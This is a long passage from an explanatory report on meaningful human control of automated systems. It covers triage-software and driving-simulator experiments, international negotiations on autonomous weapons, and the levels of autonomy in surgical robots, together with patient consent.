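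Everyone also went through the arrangements in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. Order did affect the results in *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams* (2019), where people directed robots at a distant site, sometimes by agreeing to actions that a robot assistant proposed and sometimes by choosing the robots and destinations themselves. Handing over control first led to more trust that the robot would not make errors.

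Feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control, but it still matters for safety. Somebody who doesn't feel responsible for a machine's decisions has less reason to check them.

### How four harmless answers can move a patient

The software in the first experiment gave each patient a score. Severe symptoms counted for 3 points, average symptoms for 2 and mild symptoms for 1. A patient needed at least 2.5 for intensive care and at least 1.5 for the ward.

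Before the software took over any decisions, the participant answered four questions about which patients to prioritise, one each on age, profession, gender and family. For each, they could choose a group or "no priority". A patient in the chosen group gained 0.25 points, and a patient outside it lost 0.25.

Suppose a doctor gives priority to people under 60, to medical workers and to people with children, and chooses "no priority" for gender. The software would score two patients like this:

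| | Bus driver, 64, no children | Nurse, 35, two children |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Severe: 3 | Average: 2 |
| Age | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Profession | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Family | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Gender | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Care | Ward | Intensive care |

The nurse gets intensive care and the bus driver, who is more seriously ill, does not. The published rule compares each score with a fixed threshold, so the bus driver would go to the ward even if intensive care had free beds.

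If the doctor had also chosen "no priority" for family, both patients would score exactly 2.5 and both would qualify. With one bed left, the software working alone would give it to whoever came first. The software that divided the work would pass both cases to the human.

The doctor probably didn't foresee any of this from the questions alone. Each answer puts half a point between patients inside and outside the preferred group, so two answers can cancel a whole level of illness and three can outweigh it. Most people would take "prioritise patients below 60" as a way to choose between two equally ill patients. To predict the actual effect, the doctor would need to know the weights and thresholds, which is a matter of system understanding, and to imagine a patient like the bus driver, which takes anticipatory awareness.

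A designer could make this much easier by having the software show the doctor every case in which the social factors change the care, so that the doctor can judge whether each result is acceptable. Three levels of symptoms and four social factors with two values each make only 48 kinds of patient, and with this doctor's answers, the social factors change the care for eight of them. A robot in a village can encounter far more than 48 situations, but its operator could still review a sample of the cases in which one preference changes what the robot does.

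### What happened with 21 people who weren't doctors

Van den Bosch and colleagues ran the second experiment in February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would soon have to ration care. They recruited 21 people from outside medicine, with an average age of 27. The task included three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Everyone worked alone first, then tried the other three arrangements in random order.

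To measure subjective control, the researchers asked participants to rate statements on matters such as time pressure and how well they could keep an overview. They also showed participants four of their patients again and asked how satisfied they were with the decisions. For normative control, a former or serving ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience had judged beforehand which decisions would fit the guidelines for each patient.

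To measure moral control, the researchers compared each decision with the participant's stated views on age, gender, marital status and profession. A decision scored +1 if it agreed with those views, −1 if it went against them and 0 if it was unrelated.

| Measure | Alone | Advice | Divided work | Instruction beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of control | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
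| Decisions that fitted the guidelines | Fewest | Second most | Most | Not significantly different from working alone |
| Simulated patients who survived | Fewer | More | More | Fewer |
| Agreement with the person's values, from −1 to +1 | −0.02 | 0.12 | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Moral load, the effort and discomfort of moral choices | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lowest |

According to the paper's abstract, participants could exercise more control with advice or divided work. That fits the results on guidelines, but participants' own ratings of control did not differ significantly between the arrangements. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that one of the statements participants rated was ambiguous, because people asked whether "my decisions" had led to a good distribution of care might have left out the software's decisions.

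Only 54 percent of all decisions matched the guidelines. Some departures were inevitable, because there were too few beds to give everyone the care the guidelines called for. The expert had also judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A participant who sent a very ill but fit patient to the ward, to save a bed for someone worse, could break the guidelines for one patient and do more good overall. Van den Bosch and colleagues think many participants planned ahead like this, but the experiment can't confirm it.

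Dividing the work between the human and the software produced the closest adherence to the guidelines. The software passed a patient to the human under fixed conditions, such as when the right kind of bed was full or several patients had similar scores. It didn't have to work out whether a case was morally sensitive. The result supports teams that use simple triggers to hand decisions to a person, but it is much weaker evidence for robots that have to recognise moral problems by themselves.

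The moral measure did not work. Scores were close to zero everywhere, even when the software had the participant's preferences built in. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame their questionnaire, which asked for opinions about marital status or age in the abstract and probably didn't make people think very hard. The scoring also seems to be at fault, because if a participant favoured married people, sending a married patient home counted as going against that preference, even if the patient had only mild symptoms and home was the right place.

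Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that prior control contributes little to meaningful human control. The experiment somewhat supports this, but it tested a very limited form of prior control. Participants answered at most eight short questions, and the researchers wrote the rest of the rule. The researchers had also changed the rule since the first experiment, so that a patient now needed 3 points for intensive care. Severe symptoms still gave exactly 3, and five personal characteristics together could add or subtract up to 1 point.

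For a participant with no social preferences, the default age setting subtracts 0.1 from the score of a severely ill 65-year-old of average fitness who doesn't work in health care. The score falls to 2.9, and the patient goes to the ward even if every intensive care bed is empty. A rule this sensitive may partly explain why fewer patients survived. An instructor who had tested the rule on a few patients and corrected it might have done considerably better.

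Participants felt less moral burden when the software made the choices. This is not necessarily a benefit, because someone who decides who gets a hospital bed should probably feel some of that burden. The participants had no medical training, and Van den Bosch and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to hospitals.

### Steering together or taking turns

The triage software did not move anything, but *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tested people's control over a moving car, though only in a simulator. Twenty-four drivers wore virtual reality headsets and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour and had to overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles.

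The drivers tried two ways of dividing the steering with the automation. In shared steering, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, and the driver could feel the automation's force. In traded steering, the automation steered until the driver applied more than a small force, which gave the driver full control. The automation began to take over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second.

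During every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed the rider, and the driver had to correct it to avoid a crash. With shared steering, drivers reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster, kept a slightly larger margin of time before a possible collision, and needed less force at the wheel.

This fits the idea that people stay more alert when they have something to do. But the researchers detected the driver's reaction differently for each kind of steering, which may account for some of the difference. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, and after a few drives they had good reason to expect it. They drove for only about 14 minutes in total, so we can infer little from the experiment about how someone would react after watching a car drive perfectly for a month.

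After each drive, the participants rated their experience on questions based on four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed for systems under meaningful human control. These are a clear limit on the situations in which the system may operate, compatible representations of the situation in the human and the machine, a human with enough ability and authority to control the system, and a link from the machine's actions to a person aware of their responsibility. The questions covered parts of the last three. Participants rated shared steering higher for control, understanding the car and working with it. These comparisons were exploratory, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

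George and colleagues had also predicted 15 links between how people drove and how they rated the experience. The data supported only the prediction that drivers would feel less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. Contrary to another prediction, slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control. George and colleagues suggest that people who reacted late had to make bigger corrections and so felt they were doing more.

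The one confirmed link is less reassuring than it sounds, because the car followed a recorded path and never adapted to the driver. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood by adjusting the forces in the steering wheel, without making the car respond any better to what they want.

Drivers felt about equally responsible under both kinds of steering, unlike the health professionals, who felt less responsible when software decided for them. The drivers could always intervene, and the researchers had told them they needed to. Feeling responsible helps drivers pay attention, but it also means people may accept responsibility for a system simply because someone told them to, even if its design gives them a poor chance of preventing a crash.

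### Which results apply to robots

The triage experiments tested decision software. Every participant saw the patient's symptoms clearly listed on a card, whereas a robot would first have to detect them, perhaps in bad light and through a coat. No communication link failed, and nobody had to stop a moving machine. The survival and guideline figures therefore don't measure how a drone or a robot dog would perform.

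The problem with the scoring rule does apply to robots, because any robot that weighs one value against another can combine harmless instructions into a result nobody wanted. The discomfort of watching a machine one can't overrule probably applies too. Keeping an overview may be harder with robots. The triage software filled beds on the same screen the person was using, but a robot may change things in a room its operator can't see.

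The steering results apply most directly to machines that a person holds or steers continuously, such as a powered wheelchair or a surgical robot whose handles push back. George and colleagues hope that their method will also be useful in aviation, robotics and health care. It may well be, since it starts with a conflict between the person's goal and the machine's (the person wants the drone to avoid the mourners, but its planner is set to favour the shortest route) and then compares behaviour with experience. The finding that shared steering speeds up reactions doesn't help the operator of a drone that is out of contact.

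Experiments with actual robots have measured other things. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes one in which each participant worked with two wheeled robots to scan codes that marked items as safe or damaged. For half the participants, communications failed for three minutes. Anyone who called a robot during that time got a message that it was unavailable, while the robots continued along their route. Hidden human operators controlled the robots, so the experiment tested people's trust, not the robots' abilities.

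Researchers could use the same design to test control by staging a procession, cutting the link and asking the operator what the drone is doing at that moment, then comparing the answer with the flight record. They could also supplement questionnaires with eye tracking and observations of behaviour. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites a study that used both to judge whether an operator of two simulated robots had high or low situation awareness, and was right 74 percent of the time. That is too unreliable for deciding whether a particular person may supervise a robot, but it could show which of two control patterns leaves operators better informed.

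## Weapons and the rules on human control

In the triage experiments, the researchers chose the guidelines that participants had to follow. Armies already have such guidelines in the law of war. Governments agree that this law applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles, but disagree about whether it is enough. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they gave themselves two more years to work on new rules but did not decide whether those rules would be binding.

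### The three duties of an attacker

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), any use of force must follow rules that include distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker takes to spare civilians.

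These duties fall on people and states. Even if a machine hits only lawful targets, someone must have had good reason to expect that it would, and the control pattern affects whether anyone can have that reason.

Distinction depends on what people are doing as well as who they are. The law protects a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a civilian who joins the shooting loses protection while doing so. Somebody therefore has to look at a human target shortly before the attack. A pilot or crew with live video can do this, though they may still misjudge the target, as in Uruzgan. A supervisor who must approve each attack can also do it if the machine shows the evidence and not just a label such as "hostile". A supervisor who can only veto attacks may not have enough time to check.

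With prior control, the operator has to describe lawful targets in advance. This can work for a warship or an air-defence radar, which civilians hardly ever use. It works badly for people, because a description written in the morning can't identify who will have surrendered by the afternoon. If the operator gives a goal such as "destroy the enemy forces in this valley", the software has to distinguish lawful targets itself. In a human-robot team, the robot could alert a soldier when someone raises their hands, but only if it detects the gesture.

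A person can judge proportionality for one known target under any pattern of control, but the judgement is harder when the weapon chooses among several targets. Suppose a weapon may attack any one of five radars. Four stand in open ground, where the commander expects no civilian deaths, and the fifth stands beside a block of flats, where an attack would probably kill 20 people. If the weapon is equally likely to choose each radar, the expected number of deaths is 4. A commander might accept that number for an important radar but would not approve an attack on the fifth. The commander therefore has to check every target the weapon could choose, or draw the search area to exclude the flats.

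The military gain from a strike can also shrink after launch, when a set-and-forget operator can no longer call it off. A radar is worth destroying while it threatens aircraft on their way to a target, but once the aircraft are home, even a small risk to civilians may be excessive.

Precautions include checking the target, choosing a weapon and a time of day that endanger fewer civilians, and giving a warning where possible. Much of this happens before launch, so prior control suits it fairly well. But the operator of a set-and-forget weapon can't cancel or suspend an attack after launch, which Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

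In applying this rule, it makes more sense to ask whether the army could feasibly have used a weapon that it could watch or recall than to ask only what became apparent to the operator. On that narrower reading, an operator who receives no information could never breach the rule, which would reward armies for not looking. The United States, Israel and Türkiye haven't joined the protocol, though many lawyers think the duty to call off an attack binds every state.

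### When the pilot loses a drone on its way to the target

A single attack can involve several patterns of control in less than a minute. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian article based on reporting in the Guardian, describes semi-autonomous drones used in the war between Russia and Ukraine. AI takes control for the final approach, a "last-mile" capability that could let a drone finish its attack after a jammer has cut the radio link. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always show how far humans were involved in a particular attack.

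Suppose a pilot flies such a drone by hand towards an army truck and marks the truck on the screen from 400 metres away. The software then steers the drone the rest of the way at 20 metres per second, which takes 20 seconds. The pilot is in direct operation until marking the truck, and then becomes a supervisor who can break off the attack if the designers have allowed for it. If a jammer cuts the link after 5 seconds of software steering, the last 15 seconds are prior control, because the drone is carrying out a decision that nobody can change.

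Fifteen seconds is much shorter than the Harpy's two hours, and the pilot has only just seen the target. But the earlier formula for unforeseen events would understate the risk, because it assumes that events arrive at a constant rate. People react to a drone flying at them, so the driver may jump out with his hands up or swerve into a yard full of people while the pilot can't see him.

If the software loses sight of the truck behind a house and attacks the next object that looks like a truck, the software has chosen the target. Designers could turn something like a guided torpedo into something more like an acoustic mine by lengthening the final stretch and letting the drone search again, without changing how the drone looks or how the pilot flies it.

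Flying home was a sensible response to a lost link for the village drone, but an army is unlikely to accept it for an attack, since the enemy could then protect every truck with a jammer. A reasonable compromise would be to have the drone continue its attack for a few seconds on the object the pilot marked, but turn away towards open ground if it loses track of that object. The army would miss some lawful targets, but the pilot would still have chosen every target the drone attacked.

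### Restricting a weapon to one setting

Prior control is easier to defend where there is little to foresee. Goalkeeper, a naval gun system made by the defence company Thales, shoots down missiles and can fire without human approval. Van Diggelen and colleagues write in the 2023 chapter that its automatic mode is only for use against fast incoming missiles on open water, a well-defined setting where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Using the same mode in a busy harbour would be much harder to justify.

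They describe such a setting as part of a system's moral operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system, given its design, will behave in a morally acceptable way. They would, for example, allow armed land robots on open battlefields but not in towns. Some systems can do a lot of harm and are too unpredictable to control anywhere. Their domain is empty, so restricting them to it means banning them.

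Software can enforce some of the boundaries, such as an area on the map or a minimum speed for the target. But a boundary that is easy to check may still be a poor one. An airliner cruises at about 250 metres per second and some anti-ship missiles fly at only about 300, so a gun that relied on speed alone would have little margin for error. Height and course help, since airliners rarely fly low over the water towards a ship. Even so, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as a missile partly because of the way it was flying.

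The conditions around the weapon can also change. If a warship sails from open water towards a fishing fleet, someone has to switch off the weapon's automatic mode. The crew still supervise the weapon, but they supervise its setting instead of each shot. This is much more manageable because the sea around a ship usually changes over minutes or hours, while a missile may leave only seconds to respond.

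Planners also have to anticipate situations where a boundary would fail. The UN's disarmament office lists four workshops on such problems during the expert talks in September (UNODA, 2026). The UN's disarmament research institute planned to give delegates realistic scenarios involving autonomous weapons, with questions about the law. Officers could use the same exercise to get better at foreseeing problems before they approve a weapon for a particular area.

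An enemy may take advantage of such limits. If armed robots can't enter towns, enemy fighters have one more reason to hide there, and the army may have to send soldiers after them. This is a real drawback, but the protection of hospitals creates a similar incentive, and few people conclude that armies should be free to shell them.

### A ban on weapons outside human control

Van Diggelen's group would largely let armies and designers set these boundaries, while campaigners want a treaty to set them. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots jointly call for binding prohibitions on some autonomous weapons and controls on the rest. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control.

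The three organisations warn of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. They want governments to act before armies depend on these weapons. Accountability is a concern because an operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where. An operator who doesn't know the target can hardly have weighed the harm of striking it, unless they checked all the possible targets beforehand.

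Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that a ban on weapons without meaningful human control would be hard to verify. An inspector can test a shell for an illegal chemical but has no comparable test for control, because control is a relationship between people, a machine and its surroundings. They add that a ban could lead to more deaths if it forced soldiers to face direct fire in place of a robot, and they fear that a badly defined ban would put irresponsible limits on the countries that accepted it.

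A ban would be hard to verify, but that shouldn't rule it out. Inspectors can't tell from an army's equipment whether it will spare prisoners either, and courts still convict people for killing them. After an attack, investigators could ask for the orders, the target descriptions and the flight record, much as they did after Uruzgan. The added risk to soldiers is a better argument against a total ban than against a ban on weapons that search for people to attack. A robot that searches a building under a soldier's control can keep that soldier out of the line of fire without choosing anyone to kill.

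The definition could also leave a ban with almost nothing to prohibit. China publicly supported a ban in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues consider the criteria it attached technologically and logically implausible. If they are right, China could support the ban without giving up any weapon it might build.

### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC doesn't want to ban all autonomous weapons. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reports that armies already use them against missiles, radars and warships, generally away from civilians and often under human supervision, but warns that these constraints are loosening. The ICRC's proposals would turn much of the existing practice into law.

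The main proposal in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) is to prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger or whose target description represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawfully killing civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects that criminals and armed groups would get hold of them, and that police forces would start to use them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

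For other targets, the ICRC would allow attacks only on military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their use, purpose or location. The working paper gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon given a description of the bus while it carried soldiers could attack it when it was full of civilians. A tank doesn't change in this way, so its description stays accurate for longer.

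This is a sensible way to limit prior control, because it allows only descriptions that are likely to remain true. An inspector could also check this limit more easily than meaningful control, by looking at which targets the software can recognise, though a later update could change them. The limit doesn't solve every problem, since a tank crew may be trying to surrender or a radar may stand next to a clinic.

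The ICRC's other proposed limits address some of the remaining problems. Since 2021 it has called for limits on how long an autonomous weapon operates, over what area and on what scale. It also wants use restricted to situations without civilians, and supervision that lets a person intervene in time and switch the weapon off. A short duration makes the forecast less likely to go out of date, a small area leaves fewer possible targets to check, and supervision gives someone a chance to notice the white flag. Taken strictly, though, the supervision requirement would rule out true set-and-forget weapons such as the Harpy, even against lawful targets.

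### Leaving the form of control to states

Some governments accept that people must exercise judgement but don't want a treaty to specify how. Van Diggelen and colleagues quote the 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British defence ministry similarly speaks of understanding what form of human involvement is appropriate to each application or context.

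The American directive requires judgement over the use of force, which need not mean approving each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", a definition that Hepworth and colleagues call the most commonly cited. A commander might therefore exercise enough judgement by choosing the place, time and kind of target before launch.

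This flexibility is justified because a rule that required approval of every shot would make Goalkeeper useless against a missile that arrives within seconds, while a rule loose enough for Goalkeeper would be far too loose for a weapon that searches a town for people to attack. The weakness of "appropriate" is that the armed forces that want the weapon also decide what is appropriate. The phrase also concerns the weapon's design, and a design that lets a commander exercise judgement doesn't ensure that the commander does.

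At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate supported human control but wanted states to choose its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting. He saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm that the law of war is meant to prevent.

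If a machine distinguished civilians from fighters better than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, insisting on using the soldier could kill more civilians. But the claim would have to be true of the particular weapon in the particular place, and the delegate offered no figures. The evidence would also need to cover whether the weapon recognises surrender and injury, which are harder to identify than a type of vehicle.

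The three positions lead to different results for different weapons, as the table shows with four examples. The entries are inferences from the published positions, since the organisations haven't all ruled on these cases.

| Weapon | Campaigners for a ban | ICRC | Judgement without a fixed form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic gun against missiles at sea | Allowed under strict controls | Allowed, with supervision | Allowed |
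| Drone that searches for a military radar | Depends on whether the operator can control it meaningfully | Allowed by the limit on targets, but only with supervision and limits on time and area | Allowed if the commander's judgement before launch is enough |
| Drone that searches for civilian trucks carrying ammunition | Probably prohibited, since the operator can't foresee which trucks are military | Prohibited, because the trucks are military only through their use | Depends on the state |
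| Drone that searches for a face | Prohibited | Prohibited | Depends on the state |

### Where the United Nations talks stand

Governments have discussed these positions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

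From 2024 to 2026, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft known as the rolling text. The December version, *Rolling Text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Theword "context-appropriate" allowed governments to agree on the phrase while disagreeing about what it required. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asking them whether the phrase would allow people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects and attacks a target. If so, control exercised beforehand could be lawful under the new rules.

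Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* reports that the chair later moved the phrase from the part of the draft about existing law to the part about obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters because if human control is already part of existing law, every state has to ensure it now, but if it is a new obligation, states that never accept the new rules can ignore it.

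The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners were already accusing leading countries of stalling. Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions and changes at the last minute. The words "context-appropriate" may have been cut, since delegates discussing the text that month spoke of "control and human judgment".

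The text still left room for interpretation. According to a United Nations transcript from the last afternoon, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It also wanted to keep autonomous functions that work within limits a person has authorised beforehand, which is close to van Diggelen's group's definition of prior control.

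In the same session, the chair explained that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what it can do, whatever its makers designed it for. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the machine picks. A weapon that picks from a class counts as autonomous. By that reasoning, a radar-hunting drone would be covered, but a drone that could only finish an attack on the truck its pilot had marked probably would not. If the same drone could also find another truck by itself, it would probably be covered even on flights where the pilot chose the target.

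By then, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The UN General Assembly had earlier asked the group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations", and in October 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November. According to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026), Russia, the United States and Israel did most to hold up the talks, mainly because they opposed a binding result. The compromise gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying the path to a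 binding instrument "is still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Both reactions are fair. The experts now have a mandate to produce an instrument, not just to keep talking, but the states that opposed a binding one can still block it in 2028. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and Israel never joined. They would get clearer rules, but perhaps without the countries that make many of the weapons.

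## Surgery, care and road vehicles

Governments have not yet agreed on who must control an autonomous weapon, but they have long had rules about who is responsible for a botched operation or a road accident, and engineers have to design their robots to fit those rules. The people at risk are also in different positions. A patient agrees to an operation and expects to benefit from it, an old person with a care robot has to live with it every day, and a pedestrian has not agreed to the risk from a robotic vehicle.

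### How much surgical robots do by themselves

An operation affects a patient's life and health, and their right to decide what happens to their own body. In most robotic surgery, a surgeon steers the instruments throughout, from the same room or another city. Some robots do more of the work themselves, and *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2021) uses a six-level scale to describe how much. The last column of the table comes from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which classified 49 robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023.

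| Level | Division of work | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No autonomy | The robot copies the surgeon's movements | Counted under level 1 |
| 1. Robot assistance | The surgeon steers throughout, with some guidance or help from the robot | 42 (86%) |
| 2. Task autonomy | The surgeon starts a task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out | 4 (8%) |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | The robot works out a plan, and the surgeon chooses or approves it | 3 (6%) |
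| 4. High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | The robot performs the whole operation without a human | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone for new hips and knees, plan prostate biopsies, and harvest hair follicles for transplants. The FDA clears most surgical robots as substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of the 49 robots.

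Experts don't always agree on a robot's level. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper, puts bone-milling robots at level 4, along with the lasers that reshape the eye to correct sight. By the table's definitions, level 3 seems right for bone-milling robots, because the surgeon approves the plan and the robots make no medical decisions afterwards. *Surgery 4.0* gives more weight to the robots' removing the bone by themselves.

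A patient cannot tell from either number at what stage the surgeon makes the decisions. With the bone robot, the surgeon checks a plan for the patient's anatomy and then watches the robot cut, which combines prior control with supervision. This works because bone keeps its shape between planning and cutting.

### Robots that stitch, clip and cut

Soft tissue stretches, slides and moves with the patient's breathing, so a plan made beforehand soon stops matching it. The table shows three experiments, none involving a human patient, in which a robot worked on soft tissue by itself.

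| Experiment | Where | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stitching bowel, 2021 | 5 samples of artificial bowel | 118 stitches | Approved the plans and corrected the robot 20 times |
| Clipping and cutting for gallbladder removal, 2025 | 8 gallbladders outside the pigs' bodies | All 8 completed | Made no corrections, but loaded clips and changed tools |
| Removing the appendix, 2026 | 4 live rabbits | 3 completed | Chose each phase and finished the fourth operation by hand |

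The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a stitching robot from Johns Hopkins University, offers its operator two plans to choose from. It measures the tissue again after each stitch, and if the tissue has moved more than 3 millimetres, the operator must approve a new plan. This fixed trigger is sensible because it returns the decision to the operator when the old approval may no longer fit. The operator still had to correct about one stitch in six, mostly in the corners.

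Surgeons doing the same job had to reposition the needle more often than STAR did. But STAR took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for surgeons who steered a da Vinci, the best-known surgical robot. Planning and supervision took up about 20 of STAR's minutes. Saeidi and colleagues also used STAR in live pigs, and *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* gives the number as four.

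The 2025 gallbladder robot, also from Johns Hopkins, needed much less help. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a da Vinci fitted with two AI models trained on recordings of people operating the robot. The first model takes in the camera images and produces an instruction in words, such as to place the next clip. The second turns that instruction into movements. When something goes slightly wrong, the first model produces a correction instead, such as "move the left gripper closer to me".

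The training data included deliberate human mistakes so that the robot could learn to recover from them. In one video on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for two tubes at once and the planning model redirects it to one. According to Newser's *Pig-Organ Trial Suggests AI Robot Surgeons Are Coming*, the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. Axel Krieger, who led the work, told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot did only the middle of three stages of gallbladder removal, though Newser describes the procedures as complete removals. In that stage, the robot clipped and cut the artery and the bile duct.

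Eight successes out of eight is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true failure rate could be as high as 31 percent. If each of the procedure's 17 steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole procedure succeeds with probability p¹⁷. A robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would therefore fail about one procedure in six. To succeed in 95 percent of procedures, it would have to get each step right 99.7 percent of the time.

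Self-correction improves these odds only when the robot can still undo its mistake, such as by moving a badly placed clip applier. It can't rejoin a bile duct it has cut in the wrong place. The tissue also didn't bleed or move with breathing. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, reports that the robot was about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon. Krieger said his team ran it slowly so that they could step in, and that they would test it on live pigs next.

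Another team has since trained a robot to remove the appendix from live animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, and trained the robot on them. In three of four other rabbits, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it and cut it with an electric current, all in 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, a safety limit stopped one of the arms before the learned software could move it. All four rabbits survived the one-week observation period.

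The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the robot which phase came next, and could take over at any moment. The researchers had built software to recognise the phases, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6 percent of the time. The robot could make the movements but needed the surgeon to track the operation's progress, a task the gallbladder robot's planning model did well in the laboratory.

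Yee and colleagues also found that the usual measure of a model's quality, how accurately it predicts the surgeon's recorded movements, can be misleading. As they let more of the image-processing network adapt to their data, the predictions steadily improved, but the share of simulated runs in which the robot pushed dangerously hard rose from 6 to 69 percent. Accurate predictions don't show that a robot is safe, so a hospital or regulator should ask how it behaves when it is in control.

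Robots may take over assisting the surgeon before they take over cutting. *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, describes a robot that trained only in simulation and then performed several surgical tasks in live animals. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* tested a robot that moves the camera for the surgeon. A surgeon with 27 years' experience never had to correct the view by hand, while one with five years' experience had to do so four times in one operation. Two operations are too few to prove much, but the robot gave less help to the less experienced surgeon, who probably needed it more.

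### Consent as prior control

Van der Waa and colleagues describe a dilemma that none of these experiments included. A brain surgeon can continue with a critical step that may damage the brain, or stop and leave the patient with a much shorter life. The patient would surely want a say but is usually unconscious at the time.

A patient under general anaesthetic is in nearly the same position as the operator of a set-and-forget robot. The patient gives instructions beforehand, learns nothing during the operation and can't step in. A good consent discussion gives the patient anticipatory awareness by covering what the surgeon might find and what the choices would then be. Like a robot's operator, the patient can agree to a particular action, forbid another, such as a blood transfusion, and leave some matters to the surgeon's judgement.

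In the American case of *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a surgeon faced a situation that his patient's instructions didn't cover. Anna Mohr had agreed to an operation on her right ear, but once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The court held that this could be battery even if he had operated skilfully and meant well, because she had not consented to it. A surgeon who finds something unexpected can often close the wound and ask the patient after they wake up, whereas a drone whose operator forgot about funerals just follows its route.

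Consent to surgery also differs from prior control of a robot because it is a permission, not an order, so the surgeon can refuse to go on. A drone's operator has to answer for the flight, but nobody blames a patient for a surgeon's mistake. The patient also doesn't have to foresee everything, because the surgeon has a professional duty to deal with the unforeseen in the patient's interest. Consent therefore requires much less of the patient than prior control requires of a robot's operator, which is acceptable because a responsible human stays in the room.

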